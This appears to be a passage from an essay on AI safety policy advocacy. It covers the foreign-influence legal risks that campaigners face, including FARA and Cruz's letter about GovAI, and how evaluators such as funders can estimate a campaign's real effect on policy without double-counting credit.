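The US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) generally requires people to register with the Justice Department if they try to influence American policy at the request or under the direction of a foreign organisation. A London foundation that funds independent research at an American university is therefore less likely to trigger this requirement than one that tells a Washington group which bill to lobby for.

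In November 2024, the Republican senator Ted Cruz wrote to the department asking it to investigate whether foreign organisations working on AI policy had broken this law. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) reproduces much of his letter. The letter focuses on the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation whose staff had met policymakers in Washington and submitted comments to federal agencies.

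Cruz's letter is an accusation, not a legal finding. In it, he also calls GovAI a "principal of a foreign agent", although FARA requires agents to register, not the foreign principals they work for. But an accusation can harm an organisation even if it fails, because the organisation has to pay lawyers and its American contacts may become reluctant to meet it. The law firm Wiley published an alert about the letter, *Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy* (2024), about two weeks later.

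The risk seems to have grown since then. In 2026 Senator Tom Cotton asked for a FARA investigation of groups that oppose data centres, alleging links to China (Fox News, *Sen Tom Cotton urges DOJ to probe Chinese bid*). Klippenstein (2026, *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents*) reports that in September the Justice Department warned citizens and non-citizens to notify the government if they further a foreign power's "goals" in any public activity. Klippenstein strongly opposes the policy. It isn't clear how prosecutors would apply the warning, but read literally, it could cover people who have never taken instructions from a foreign government.

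A separate election rule bars foreign nationals from donating to American candidates or spending money on their campaigns. AMAC, a conservative membership group, reports in *$5 Billion in Foreign Money Flooding U.S. Nonprofits, Watchdog Warns* that the House of Representatives passed a bill in July 2026 to extend the ban to contributions to ballot measures. If the bill becomes law, a European donor couldn't contribute to a Californian ballot campaign on AI safety.

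#### Backlash can reach people at home

Staying in one's own country doesn't remove the risk. DW reported that in December 2025 the United States denied visas to Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and four people from European and American campaign groups to protest European regulation of social media. France and Germany called the bans intimidation, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Sanctions Former EU Official, Others in Swipe at Europe* (2025).

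The dispute was about online speech, but the same could happen over AI. According to LexisNexis, the US government had already named Siemens, Spotify and Mistral among the European companies it might target in response to EU rules. An advocate who considers only the risk to her own career would therefore underestimate the harm from backlash, since her success might lead to retaliation against a company or another campaigner.

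Advocates can also lose credibility without breaking any rule. Leicht argues that foreign campaigns make AI safety look like someone else's project, and Cruz's letter is an example of a politician using that association. A domestic organisation making the same proposal would have been harder to attack in this way. A foreign expert may be more effective helping a local group with the technical work and letting that group decide what to ask its own government for.

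### How evaluators judge past policy work

The change in probability is probably the hardest part of the model to estimate. Past campaigns can help, but 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* warns that the effects are highly uncertain and that one's own contribution is often difficult to measure. An excellent campaign may fail because of a sudden election, while one that did very little may appear successful because the bill was going to pass anyway.

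Evaluators mainly use four methods:

- In process tracing, the evaluator lists several explanations for a decision and works out what evidence each would have left behind. She then checks drafts, emails, meeting records and interviews for that evidence.
- In contribution analysis, she writes down how the campaign was supposed to work, from the first report to the final decision, and tests each step. She also looks for other causes at each step. The result is a judgement about whether the campaign plausibly contributed, usually without a precise share of the credit.
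- With comparison cases, she looks at similar bills or governments that the campaign didn't target. This works badly if campaigners choose the bills that already have the best chance.
- With structured expert judgement, she asks people who saw the decision to estimate separately how likely it was without the campaign. They then compare their reasons and can revise their estimates. She should include opponents and officials as well as the campaign's friends.

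The methods work best together. If three officials put a bill's chance of passing without a campaign at 20%, 40% and 70%, the average of 43% hides a large disagreement. Process tracing might show that the official who said 20% had never seen an earlier draft that already contained the campaign's main proposal.

#### How much a piece of evidence should count

In process tracing, evidence is strong when it would be likely under one explanation and unlikely under the others. Suppose an evaluator initially sees a 30% chance that a think tank changed an official document, then finds that the document cites the think tank. If she would expect a citation 90% of the time when the think tank had changed the document and 60% of the time when it had not, her estimate should rise only to 39%.

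Suppose she instead finds an unusual passage that appeared in the think tank's comments and then in the next draft. If such a match would appear 40% of the time when a think tank had influence and 2% of the time when it didn't, her confidence that this one influenced the draft should rise to about 90%. These numbers are invented, but they show why one distinctive passage can be better evidence than a long list of citations.

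### Did GovAI shape an American guidance document?

Process tracing can test a claim in Cruz's letter. He wrote that GovAI "seems to have helped shape" NIST AI 800-1, the American standards agency's guidance on preventing misuse of powerful AI models. His evidence includes that the guidance cites GovAI several times and that GovAI was a member of a consortium that advised the US AI Safety Institute, as the federal testing body was then called. The letter also lists GovAI's comments to agencies and meetings with policymakers.

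NIST published the first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. Cruz complained about a conference that GovAI was co-hosting with the British AI Safety Institute in San Francisco in November 2024. The conference could have affected the second draft but not the first. GovAI's earlier research and consortium membership could have affected both.

Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 is a good explanation for why the guidance exists. It told NIST to write guidelines for AI developers within 270 days, and the first draft came out when that period ended. GovAI might have influenced the order itself, but the letter doesn't show this, and that separate claim would need its own evidence.

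The citations are weak evidence that GovAI influenced the content. Few organisations had published detailed work on the misuse of frontier models by 2024, so officials writing about the subject would probably have cited GovAI even if they had never met anyone from it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also published safety frameworks with similar ideas, so a recommendation to assess dangerous capabilities before release could have come from any of them.

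An evaluator could compare the two drafts line by line and check the public comments to see who had requested each change. A distinctive change that only GovAI had requested would be strong evidence of influence. If five companies and the British government had requested it too, GovAI's request might have made no difference. The evaluator could then ask the NIST staff who made the change what they had been reading, and check their answers against emails from the time.

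Based on the letter, GovAI's research probably informed NIST's guidance, but there is no good evidence that the guidance would have been different without it. The guidance is also voluntary, so even a clear change in its text might not have affected any developer.

Cruz had a reason to exaggerate GovAI's influence, since a powerful foreign organisation makes a better target. A non-profit writing to its donors also has a reason to exaggerate its influence. So when a campaign's supporters and opponents agree that it was very effective, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

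An evaluation should also include any harm the work did. If GovAI's work improved a few paragraphs but gave a senator a way to portray the whole document as foreign, evaluators have to subtract that harm from the benefit. Organisations rarely mention such harms in their annual reports.

### Why several people can claim the same success

Policy changes often depend on several people. Suppose a researcher invents a test for dangerous models, a campaigner persuades a senator to support it, and a congressional adviser writes it into a bill that would not have passed without all three of them. Each can truthfully say that the law exists because of her, so adding up their claims would count one law three times.

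A foundation that gave each of them $200,000 could easily make this mistake. It might report three policy successes, one for every $200,000, when it actually paid $600,000 for one. Its estimate of what the next $200,000 could achieve would then be three times too high.

Each person's claim is still useful for some decisions. If the researcher and the campaigner are certain to continue, the law depends on whether the foundation funds the adviser, so the law's full value can be credited to the last $200,000. But the foundation can't use that reasoning for all three grants and add up the results. To evaluate the grants together, it should compare what happened with what would have happened if it had funded none of them.

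Campaigners in different jurisdictions may also claim credit for the same result. A Californian campaigner may count New York's law as a success because it resembles California's, while a New York campaigner counts it as her own. In Brussels, a third may take credit for a safety framework that a developer wrote with both the EU and California in mind. If a funder uses all these claims to choose between working at home and abroad, every jurisdiction will look more promising than it is, and those where campaigns depend most on one another will look best.
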